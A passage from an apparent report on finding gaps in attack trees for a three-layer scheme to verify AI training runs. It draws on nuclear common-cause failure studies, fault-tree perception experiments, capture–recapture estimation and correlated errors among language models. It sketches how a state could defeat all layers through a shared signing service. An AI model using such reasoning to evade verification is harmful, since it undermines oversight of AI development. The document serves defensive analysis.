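| KAERI (South Korea) | 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.26 × 10⁻⁷ | about 700 times |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.40 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1,600 times |
| ÚJV Řež (Czech Republic) | 4.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.20 × 10⁻⁷ | about 3,800 times |
| VTT (Finland) | 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.53 × 10⁻⁷ | about 900 times |

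Whether or not the layers are assumed to be independent, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of less than three. Changing that assumption changes every team's estimate by a factor of at least 700.

VTT's figures account for the thousandfold drop. Only one subsystem produces the signal that relieves pressure in the reactor, and VTT put the probability that this signal fails at about 5 × 10⁻⁴ under both assumptions. VTT's scram result for independent subsystems is the square of that, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. When the subsystems can share causes of failure, its scram result is nearly half of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a β of almost 0.5 between the subsystems.

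That is more than double the IAEA's worst case for single components, probably because each subsystem has four copies of its equipment, one in each division. An isolated fault seldom disables a whole subsystem, so most failures that disable one have a shared cause, and many of those causes also affect the other subsystem.

The change mattered less for the plant as a whole. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage fell by only about 20 to 35 per cent, and the six estimates then lay between 5.08 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.10 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The six organisations had come close to repeating the same calculation, because nearly all the remaining risk came from the pumps and valves, which they had modelled together.

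### A limit in the software

The common groups still left some differences between the teams. The largest came from the group of 16 input modules that receive the sensors' readings. More than 65,000 combinations of two or more of these modules could fail together, and none of the available risk programs could handle them all.

NRG and ÚJV Řež used a shortcut in their program that treated any shared failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16. Most such failures would leave the system working. According to Porthin and colleagues, the shortcut made the modules' contribution to the risk about ten times larger than in the other models. NRG put the contribution at 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, while the four teams with other workarounds put it between 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.8 × 10⁻⁵.

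If we replace NRG's figure for the modules with VTT's, NRG's scram result falls from 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, slightly below VTT's. The shortcut therefore accounts for essentially all of the gap between the two results, which a reader who saw only the totals might have taken for a disagreement about the reactor.

Totals can also be similar for different reasons. VTT assumed that copies of the same software always fail together, while GRS assumed that they rarely do. GRS also used a simpler model for shared failures, which made hardware contribute more to the result. GRS's scram result is only about a third higher than VTT's, but software accounts for two-thirds of VTT's result and about 3 per cent of GRS's. The two analyses would therefore lead an engineer to improve different parts first.

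The level of detail made little difference. EDF's model had 64 basic events and KAERI's had 2,664, yet their scram results differed by only 5 per cent. Porthin and colleagues conclude that models of any level of detail give essentially the same results if they are correct and use the same assumptions.

### Do separate groups fail separately?

The DIGMAP teams couldn't check whether the protection system's subsystems would really share failures, because the system was fictional. Records from real reactors can at least show how often a shared cause affects components that analysts treat as separate. Stiller, Gänßmantel and colleagues (2016), in *Common Cause Failures Exceeding CCF Groups*, examined 847 actual or potential common-cause failures at German pressurised water reactors up to 2002. In 123 of them (14.5 per cent), the cause had affected components that German guidelines put in different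 groups.

Stiller and colleagues then looked at emergency diesel generators. A modern German plant of this type has four large generators and four smaller ones in bunkers. Analysts usually treat these as two separate groups because the engines differ, although the manufacturer is often the same. On that assumption, the probability that shared causes would disable all eight during a ten-hour emergency was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. When they allowed for causes that could disable both groups, it was 9.3 × 10⁻⁶, about eight times as high. This second estimate is very uncertain because it rests on few events and on experts' judgement of which of them could have disabled both groups.

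They first tried putting all eight generators in one group, but rejected this as too pessimistic because most shared causes affect only one type of generator. They then used three overlapping groups: the large generators, the small ones, and all eight. This lets analysts allow for causes that affect both types without assuming that every cause does.

*Expending the Scope of ICDE* (Brück, Kreuser and colleagues, 2016) describes an example of such a cause. At one German plant, staff disabled the automatic start of all eight generators for a test and didn't restore it afterwards, because the test instructions were misleading. For about 15 hours, the generators would not have started automatically, although staff could still have started them by hand. The plant was shut down for refuelling, and the generators were not needed. The two groups of generators had different engines, but this gave no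 protection because both groups shared a set of written instructions.

At Byron in the United States in 2012 and at Forsmark in Sweden in 2013, a fault in one phase of the connection to the power grid unbalanced the voltage throughout the plant and made many electric motors in several groups unavailable at once. Engineers knew in theory that this could happen, but according to Brück and colleagues nobody had assessed or modelled it. They observe that failures that cross groups are often hard to assign to any one component. Similarly, the signing service belongs to none of the three layers.

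### Agreement that comes from a shared assumption

The DIGMAP teams agreed closely once they had adopted common groups. Their scram results differed by a factor of 2.3 when they assumed shared causes and by a factor of 2.8 when they assumed independent subsystems. Because the teams agreed about equally well under either assumption, their agreement is not evidence that the groups were right. Porthin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question which assumptions are most appropriate.

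A defender of such exercises can point out that the comparison exposed errors. For each type of failure, the teams investigated any result that differed from VTT's by more than a factor of two. They found that someone had read a failure rate per day as a rate per hour, or the reverse, a 24-fold error. They also corrected a setting for equipment tests and some calculations of shared failures. The common groups helped, because a 24-fold error is easy to overlook when the results already vary enormously. Porthin and colleagues recommend that separate organisations, such as a supplier and a regulator, build and compare models while a real system is still being designed or licensed.

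This is a good reason to compare models, and even to fix some assumptions while doing so. But a comparison reveals errors only where the models differ. If all six teams had wrongly treated the subsystems as independent, every figure could have passed the check, and the scram result would still have been about a thousand times too low.

Some agreement between teams comes from clarifying facts. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report on another comparison, in which six organisations calculated the effects of a radioactive release. The results varied partly because the teams interpreted the task differently, and three rounds of clarification reduced that variation. Analysts can similarly use the design documents to settle how the votes work in a protection system. They can't use those documents to settle how often an unknown cause will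 disable both subsystems, so a common answer to that question is only a convention until someone finds evidence for it.

DIGMORE, a successor to DIGMAP, adds a second protection system of a different design and a hard-wired backup. Its five participating organisations therefore have to judge how much two dissimilar systems share. This is closer to the problem of a verification scheme with several kinds of layer. In July 2026, Dang and colleagues expected the Nuclear Energy Agency's safety committee to endorse the final report by the end of the year.

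### Independence in a dependency map

Several teams could easily make this mistake with a dependency map. Suppose six teams study the three-layer scheme after a briefing that describes the layers as independent. Each team estimates that a state could defeat any one layer with a probability of about 0.1, so they all report a probability of about 0.001 for defeating all three. Their agreement would come mostly from the briefing. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the state controls the signing service, and can therefore defeat every layer, the true probability is about 0.05, roughly fifty times higher.

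Designers would learn more if the teams drew their maps before agreeing on anything and kept those first versions. If the teams first settle on a common list and publish only the final map, readers can't tell which entries the teams disputed.

The map should also record each claim of independence and the reason for it, since a blank space doesn't show whether anyone looked for a shared dependency. "Different companies make the chips and the meters" is a reason, but it covers only manufacturing causes. The chips and the meters could still share a signing service, software library or maintenance contractor. Overlapping groups, like those for the diesel generators, would let the designers record that two layers are separate in one respect and connected in another.

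Where the evidence doesn't settle whether the layers are independent, designers can report the result under both assumptions, as the DIGMAP teams did. But they shouldn't simply borrow a β of 0.1 from nuclear engineering. That figure describes how often accidents disable several components at once, whereas a state that wants to hide a training run would deliberately look for a way to defeat several layers at once.

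## Why people do not notice missing branches

The designers of a verification scheme can ask an outsider to look for anything missing from their dependency map. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice such gaps by removing half of the named branches from a fault tree and asking people to judge what was left.

### A car that fails to start

The tree was about a car that won't start, a problem most drivers know. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". In a later account, *Facts vs. Fears*, the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) report that 93 college students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel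 and engine branches.

The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimate how many of the delays were due to each category on their page. They were told that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, which was why the tree also had an "all other problems" category.

Deleting a branch from a diagram doesn't change how cars break down, so the delays that belonged to the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". The students with the full tree attributed 19.5 of the 100 delays to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to all other problems, a total of 46.8. The students whose tree lacked the first three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put 14.0.

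That is almost what we would expect if people had noticed nothing. They would have divided the 100 delays among the remaining categories in the same proportions as before, and "all other problems" would have got 12.8. The table gives the same comparison for the other pruned tree and for a group of professional mechanics.

| Who judged | Branches removed | Delays that "all other problems" should get | What it would get if nobody noticed the gap | What it got |
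|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1 | 9.7 | 21.5 |

The figures for how much "all other problems" should get are based on estimates by people who saw the full tree, not on records of breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depended on how the researchers drew the tree, but it does not show which answers were more accurate.

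In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought it less likely that a car would fail to start. A missing branch can therefore make the listed causes look more important and the whole system look more reliable.

### Mechanics did better, but not well

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, corrected for the missing branches more than the students did, although Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to them as lay people. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics gave "all other problems" about half of what it should have had, and the students gave it less than a third. On a scale from noticing nothing to correcting fully, the mechanics got about a third of the way and the students 4 per cent. Only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the size of their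 advantage is uncertain.

The mechanics' error was still large, even though they almost certainly knew that cars have ignition systems. Those who saw the full tree attributed 24.8 delays in 100 to the ignition system alone. Those who saw the pruned tree attributed only 21.5 to all causes missing from it, including the ignition system.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found, in its first experiment, that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but that even they did not allow fully for the missing branches.

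Doctors make a similar mistake in diagnosis. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. Doctors with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. The two figures should have been equal, because they cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis got 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one.

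A short list can also change what people do. The same researchers told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for years. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32 per cent did. Both versions included a note that many diagnoses were possible.

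### More detail, and one branch drawn as two

Fischhoff and colleagues also tested versions of the car tree that left nothing out but gave more detail, either throughout the tree or in some of its branches. The added detail had only small effects on people's judgements. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a very detailed tree does not seem much more complete than a sparse one.

Splitting a branch had a clearer effect. When the researchers presented one branch as two, people thought the problems it covered were more important. In the three-layer scheme, an analyst could split "defeat on-site inspection" into "give the inspectors a false register" and "keep the inspectors out of a building". Readers might then worry more about inspection, although the scheme would be the same.

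People may do this partly because they tend to give every listed category an equal share. Fox and Rottenstreich presented evidence for this tendency in 2003, and *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that it persists when people give a range instead of a single probability. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated the 2003 work and found support for it, though the effect depended more on context than they had expected.

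This tendency complicates the results for the car. An equal share is about 14 delays in 100 on a tree with seven categories and 25 on a tree with four. Pruning the tree would therefore raise people's estimates for "all other problems" even if nobody suspected that anything was missing. This effect may explain some of the small allowance that people seemed to make for the missing branches.

### Forgotten, misfiled or trusted

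Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for why people assign too little probability to "all other problems". One is *availability*, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues found, for instance, that people thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes did, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. A branch labelled "all other problems" doesn't remind people of specific faults the way one labelled "ignition system" does.

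Another explanation is *ambiguity*. Someone may think of a corroded cable, which could belong to the starting system, but file it under "battery" because the tree has no starting-system branch. They then assign too small a share to "all other problems" even though they haven't forgotten the cause.

The third is *credibility*. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, leaving only rare ones for "all other problems". If so, they are reasoning sensibly from a misleading diagram, and they would be more careful with a tree they had less reason to trust.

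Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate availability, ambiguity and credibility. They isolated availability by observing which causes people thought of, assessed ambiguity by separately observing how people sorted causes into categories, and tested credibility by varying how believable the story behind the tree was. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity adds to the problem whenever a tree's designers can't remove it. People had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall.

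Redelmeier and colleagues considered a similar objection, that people take a question about a particular possibility as a hint that it is likely. They doubt that this is the full explanation. They asked 52 expert physicians about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for one to ten years, or living for more than ten years. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, but the average estimates still added up to 164 per cent.

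Forgetting can't explain that result either, because no physician forgets that a patient may live for another five years. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute it to attention, saying that people give a possibility more weight when someone spells it out. So a reader can underrate an attack that isn't on the diagram even after thinking of it.

The evidence against credibility as an explanation may not fully apply to professional reviews. A cover story in a psychology experiment has much less authority than a signed report from a respected engineering firm or government laboratory. A reviewer who has to explain to senior colleagues why their tree is incomplete also has reasons to trust it that students in an experiment do not have.

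### Extending the tree

If people overlook missing causes because those causes don't come to mind, an obvious remedy is to have them extend the tree by generating more causes themselves. Dubé-Rioux and Russo, who found the same bias among managers in 1988, proposed this remedy.

How well listing causes of failure helps people notice missing ones seems to depend on how much they know about the subject. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to generate more causes of failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to generate fewer. Producing a longer list felt harder, and people seem to have taken this as a sign that other problems were rare. Further experiments showed that people who knew little about the subject relied on how easily causes came to mind, while those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled.

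Extending the tree should therefore help a mechanic, because every extra cause counts as evidence that the original was incomplete. But it could mislead a novice. A novice asked for ten more ways to defeat the three-layer scheme might get stuck after four and conclude that the tree was nearly complete. Getting stuck is evidence of completeness only if the searcher would probably have found another attack if one existed. Even experienced security engineers may be close to novices when the system is a new kind of verification scheme.

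Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to eliminate the bias, but they advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare equally specific possibilities. A designer could replace "any other way to hide the run" with "corrupt something that all three layers rely on", "recruit someone with access to all three" and "train the model at a site that no layer covers".

Breaking up a category is safer for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. The physicians' 164 per cent shows that people can give too much weight to possibilities spelled out for them, and all four groups gave estimates higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. A longer list will therefore probably raise people's estimate of the danger even if their original estimate was not too low.

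### Reading a tree and drawing one

In the car experiments, people judged a tree that somebody else had drawn. The results therefore apply most directly to reviewers and to officials who decide how far to trust a finished analysis. The experiments give good reason to doubt that these readers will notice even a large gap unprompted.

A careful reviewer might still do better than the mechanics, who were asked to divide up 100 delays, not to look for missing branches. But Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, explains why omissions are hard to find. He argues that experts are probably fairly good at finding mistakes in an analysis, because a mistake such as the wrong kind of gate in a fault tree gives them a cue, but a missing input to an OR gate does not. To judge that a tree is complete, an expert probably has to compare it with complete and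 incomplete trees for similar systems, and with the omissions typical of them.

Strigini presents an argument rather than an experiment, and he acknowledges that his sources favour a pessimistic view of human judgement. But he reasonably argues that acquiring this kind of expertise requires seeing many similar problems and learning the right answers. A mechanic finds out what was wrong with a car when a repair gets it to start again. A reviewer of trees for AI agreements has few past cases to learn from, and may never find out about a missing attack if nobody uses it or if whoever uses it hides it successfully.

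The pruning experiments provide less direct evidence about the people who draw a tree, because they did not measure how many branches an analyst leaves out or whether the analyst senses a gap. Availability should affect analysts too, and perhaps more strongly. The researchers chose which branches to hide from the mechanics, and these included faults that any mechanic would recognise. An analyst, however, often omits branches because they didn't come to mind, and must then rely on the same memory to find them.

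The warfarin groups' misplaced confidence is consistent with this, as are the overly narrow error ranges that teams of risk analysts gave for their own results. But neither finding isolates the cause as clearly as the car experiments do for readers.

A gap is more serious in an attack tree than in the car tree. The car tree had a box for all other causes, and the instructions drew attention to it. The tree for the three-layer scheme has no such box, so the forgotten attack gets no weight. A forgotten cause of 1 in 100 breakdowns also hardly matters to a driver, whereas an attacker can choose a forgotten attack every time.

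A reviewer can avoid some of this by drawing a tree from a plain description of the system before opening the analysts' version. The reviewer then starts without the analysts' categories, and the two sides can settle whether an attack that appears on only one tree belongs on the other. This does not remove the reviewer's own blind spots or fill gaps in the description.

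## Estimating how much was missed and reducing it

If a reviewer draws a tree before seeing the analysts' version, the designers have two independent lists of attacks. They can use the overlap to estimate how many attacks both lists missed. The method, *capture–recapture*, comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

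### Two lists and their overlap

Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, explain the calculation for two inspectors who look for defects in a software document. Suppose the document has N defects, and the inspectors find any given defect with probabilities p₁ and p₂. On average they find n₁ = Np₁ and n₂ = Np₂ defects, with m = Np₁p₂ in common. Nobody knows the probabilities, but they cancel out:

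n₁n₂ / m = (Np₁ × Np₂) / (Np₁p₂) = N

The two hospital teams that analysed antibiotics each listed 50 failures, and 17 failures were on both lists. The estimated total is therefore 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The teams found 83 distinct failures between them, which leaves about 64 that neither listed. Each list would then be 34 per cent complete, and the pooled list 56 per cent.

This figure is rough. With just 17 failures in common, chance alone gives a 95 per cent interval of about 100 to 185 for the total. The estimate also depends on how strictly the reader matches failures between the lists. Accepting only 12 matches would give a total of 208, and accepting 25 would give 100.

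The calculation also requires the lists to be independent, so that being on one list makes a failure no more or less likely to be on the other. For each team, all failures must be equally easy to find, and every entry must be a real failure of the same system. The antibiotic teams worked at different hospitals, so some failures may have existed at only one of them. That would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high. Mistaken entries would also raise the estimate, because few of them would be on both lists.

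### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

A more worrying error comes from failures that are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a process has 460 ways to fail. Each team has a 1 in 2 chance of finding each of the 60 obvious ones and a 1 in 20 chance of finding each of the 400 obscure ones. On average, each team lists 30 obvious failures and 20 obscure ones, 50 in all, and the two lists share 15 obvious failures and 1 obscure one. The formula then gives 50 × 50 / 16, or about 156, which is about a third of the true total.

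These counts are almost the same as the real ones for the antibiotics. The hospital data therefore fit a process with 147 equally visible failures about as well as one with 460 failures, most of them obscure. Failures that neither team could ever think of don't affect the counts, so there could be any number of them.

If both teams find the same things easy and the same things hard, the estimate tends towards:

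N × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

An estimate based on the overlap between two teams' lists comes out too low unless every item is equally easy to find, because the average of the squared detection probabilities is never smaller than the square of their average. But if the teams have different strengths, such as one knowing about chips and the other about inspections, their lists will overlap little and the estimate may be too high. An overestimate is the safer mistake for a verification scheme, and such teams should also find more between them.

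The antibiotic teams shared at least one blind spot, since both overlooked omitted doses. Their total of 147 may therefore be too low, although the differences between the hospitals raise it.

### Estimates from more than two lists

With several lists, analysts can allow for some items being harder to find than others. One such method is the *jackknife*. If k lists contain S distinct items, and f₁ of those items are on only one list, its simplest version is:

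N ≈ S + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

Removing one list from the pool removes the items that only that list contained, which is f₁/k items on average. If that number is large, each list is still adding many items that the others missed, and many more probably remain to be found. If every item is on several lists, the pooled list is probably closer to complete.

In the example with 460 failures, five teams would find about 149 distinct ones, about 91 of them on only one list. The jackknife estimate of the total is 149 + 91 × 4/5, or about 222. This is closer than 156 but still less than half of the actual 460.

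Most tests of these methods come from software inspection, where researchers can sometimes find out the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues used inspections from 1994 and 1995 in which software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read requirements documents for satellite ground software. Later stages of development had revealed all the defects. The researchers formed every possible group of two to six inspectors, calculated an estimate for each and compared it with the true number.

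They warn that many capture–recapture methods are accurate on the whole but occasionally produce wildly wrong estimates, and users can't tell when this has happened. In one of their examples, inspectors found 13 of 15 defects, each found by at least two people. The simple jackknife would estimate the total at 13. Another method, which fits a falling curve to the number of inspectors who found each defect, estimates it at about 28.

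The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the number of lists. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors no method was accurate enough, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates, and proposed a correction based on experience. But Briand, El Emam and colleagues separately tried to correct estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, and found that this approach has limits both in theory and in their data. Designers of AI verification schemes also lack a comparable set of earlier cases.

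*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, reports that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field lacked experience using it in practice. The method therefore has reasonable support for software documents and four or more inspectors. Estimating from two teams' lists of attacks on a verification scheme is much harder. Designers should treat such an estimate as a warning about missing items, and a low estimate does not prove that few are missing.

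### What another team adds

If each of k independent teams has probability p of finding an item, the chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table compares a p of 34 per cent, as in the simple estimate for the antibiotics, with a p of 2 per cent.

| Teams | Share found if p = 34% | Share found if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 2% |
| 2 | 56% | 4% |
| 3 | 71% | 6% |
| 5 | 87% | 10% |
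| 10 | 98% | 18% |

Five teams would find most of the easier items but miss 90 per cent of the harder ones, which each team has a 2 per cent chance of finding. It would take 35 teams to have a better than even chance of finding a particular one of these, and 114 to have a 90 per cent chance.

Adding teams until a new one contributes almost nothing is a poor test of completeness. If a scheme had 100 items of each kind, the tenth team would add only two or three new items, although 83 would still be missing, nearly all of them from the harder group. An opponent who deliberately looks for what the analysts missed would search among those 83.

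### Planting known flaws

Designers can also test a team by planting flaws for it to find, a method called *seeding*. They might write a description of the three-layer scheme that contains 20 hidden dependencies. For instance, the power meters and the inspectors' register might get their software updates from the same contractor. The team then analyses the description without knowing what the designers planted.

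If the team finds 12 of the 20, the best estimate of its success rate is 60 per cent, but because 20 flaws is a small sample, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. If the same team also finds 30 genuine flaws, the estimated total of genuine flaws is 30 / 0.6 = 50, but it could be anywhere from 37 to 83 based on that interval. Even a team that found all 20 might have a true success rate of only 83 per cent.

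Seeding is a form of capture–recapture in which the designers' planted flaws serve as the first list. Because the designers know exactly what is on that list, the test needs only one team. But the result applies to genuine flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Designers can plant only flaws they have thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that the team would find attacks that would not occur to the designers.

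Organisers of security competitions use this method on a large scale. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, describe the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which autonomous systems looked for bugs that the organisers had planted in software. The systems found most of the planted bugs and 18 real ones. This shows that programs that do well on planted bugs can also find real ones, but it doesn't show what share of the real ones they found.

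### Checklists, incident records and outsiders

Pooling the findings of independent teams has the most direct evidence, because anyone can count what the second team adds. In both the antibiotic and the vehicle studies, the second team added a good deal. But pooling doesn't fill gaps that all the teams share, so designers also need ways to direct analysts to places they would otherwise miss.

A checklist can reduce how much analysts miss, but few experiments show by how much. The students who used STRIDE on the online newspaper still overlooked most of the threats in its catalogue, and no comparison group worked without STRIDE. Sonderen compared two manuals, and his participants rated the fuller one 38 per cent higher for helping them discover attacks, but these ratings don't measure how many real attacks they still missed.

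A *taxonomy* sorts known attacks into categories and can serve as a checklist for a particular kind of system. *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, by Fraile, Ford and colleagues, starts from a taxonomy to analyse a cash machine at a petrol station. The team took the categories from industry reports of past crimes, such as card skimming, ram raids and malware, then refined them into a tree. The work took four people six days, and one branch of the tree covered 900 different attacks.

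Fraile and colleagues used the taxonomy to check the tree for completeness, and compared the attacks in the tree with those they expected to find. The comparison exposed a mistake, an AND node instead of an OR, which had produced absurd attacks that needed both explosives and malware. But comparing the tree with expected attacks can't reveal attacks the team didn't expect. The team considered the taxonomy very helpful, and they may well be right, but no other team analysed the same machine without one for comparison.

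They also tested the tree's numbers against crime records. The tree gave a likelihood of 0.272 for card skimming, compared with about 0.3 in historical data. This is reassuring about that branch, but analysts can get the right total from a tree with missing attacks if they set the other values too high.

Incident records are better at filling particular gaps, such as the antibiotic teams' omitted doses, but they cover only past events that someone reported. Designers of the three-layer scheme could use records from elsewhere, such as those of attacks on signing services for ordinary software, but they would have to judge which cases apply.

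Outsiders know different things and are less committed to the original design. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a company's own engineers, hired penetration testers and members of the public who report bugs for a reward each tend to find different classes of flaw. That is a reason to use all three, although the paper mentions the pattern only as a limitation of its data and doesn't measure it. In the antibiotic study, one reply from a doctor who had not taken part revealed steps that both teams had missed.

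A more demanding version is to have outsiders attack the system. Fraile and colleagues describe a 2001 exercise for DARPA in which an attacking team played a well-funded opponent, such as a foreign intelligence agency. The team carried out its attacks without being detected, then gave DARPA its attack tree to help improve the defences. Unlike a checklist, such an exercise tests whether attacks work, but Fraile and colleagues say many companies can't afford one.

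### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Designers could cheaply get a dozen more lists of attacks or failure modes by asking a dozen language models. How much these lists add depends on whether the models overlook different things.

Many experiments show that language models make overlapping mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choices. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A pool of more accurate models may therefore be less diverse.

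More recent papers also found that AI models share errors. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on difficult cases, and all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of seven models was 0.285. By the usual formula, those seven models are equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285), or about 2.6, independent models. People's errors seem to be less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

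Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly with 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs was only 2.3 per cent.

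Choosing models that differ from each other may help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns that their texts had in common. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs, where 0 means no more than chance. How much the models' answers differed in meaning was almost unrelated to shared failure. Even the least similar pairs failed together more than chance would predict, and nobody has tested whether picking models this way improves a pool of models.

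### Pooling models that look for flaws

Most of these experiments used questions with one right answer, where people who consult several models often take a majority vote. When listing attacks, designers should instead keep every attack that any model suggests and then check whether it is real. A vote would discard an attack that only one model had noticed, and finding such attacks is the main reason to consult several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, which was worse than the best single model.

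Searching software for security flaws is closer to finding missing attacks. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 known flaws. Four attempts by the best model found 65 of them. One attempt by each of four leading models together found 68 on average, so using different models helped only slightly.

After four attempts each, with extra background on the code, all ten models had found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If each model had kept its own success rate but missed flaws independently of the others, all ten would have been expected to miss only about 0.03 flaws in common. Nine of the 11 were in programs written in C, which were harder for every model. The 11 flaws are like the obscure failures in the earlier example, and combining ten lists did not find them. The models were not the most capable available, and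 they all used the same prompts and tools, which may have made their results more alike. The researchers work for the company whose AI system originally found the flaws.

Galea Curmi and Wilde tested a wider range of models, including some of the most capable, on a real program whose flaws were not yet public. They ran 24 combinations of model and software tools twice each and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination found 160 of them (60 per cent), and 38 were each found by only one model, so a second model is well worth using for this kind of work.

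Their data also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws all 24 missed. The 24 lists contain 776 confirmed flaws, including ordinary bugs, and 219 of these were found by only one model. The jackknife gives 776 + 219 × 23/24, or about 986, so about 210 flaws would be on none of them. The researchers' full set of confirmed flaws includes 65 that none of these runs found, which gives the estimate some direct support.

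The same study shows a risk in removing items from the lists too early. When each model rechecked its own findings and dropped those it judged mistaken, it threw out about a tenth of the real flaws it had found. The expert vehicle team had also wrongly dismissed threats. But between 5.5 and 34.5 per cent of the security findings that the models kept were false, so someone has to check the pooled list. A reasonable compromise is to keep rejected items in a separate list, with the reason for each rejection, and have a different person or model review them.

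In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers planted defects in a set of instructions for AI agents and had models from three companies check it. Each company's model missed different defects, but together they found all of them. Like any seeding test, this covers only the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant.

None of these experiments asked models to find attacks on a verification scheme. In that task, the models may share a gap that doesn't come from their training. If the designers give ten models the same description of the three layers, and it omits the signing service, all ten may miss the attack {*s*}. Designers would probably gain more by giving different models and people different material, such as contracts, network diagrams and maintenance records, since the contractor who runs the signing service might be mentioned in only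 one of these.

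## Attack classes that nobody listed and adversaries who search for them

If a system description leaves out the signing service, ten human teams working from it can all miss that service, and so can ten language models. The harm depends on whether they missed a single attack or a whole class of attacks, and on whether an adversary is searching for what they missed.

### Missed instances and missed classes

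If analysts know an attack class, such as corrupting a service that several layers trust, a second analyst will probably find some instances that the first missed. Safeguards may also stop attacks that nobody wrote down. For example, requiring signatures from two services run by different contractors makes key theft, bribery and most other ways of corrupting a single service harder.

If nobody has thought of a class of attack, the tree lacks that node and everything that would have been under it. Pooling analysts' lists seldom fills this gap, because the omission is usually a common-cause failure among the analysts, in which nobody in the field knows the principle behind the attack or everyone shares an assumption that rules it out.

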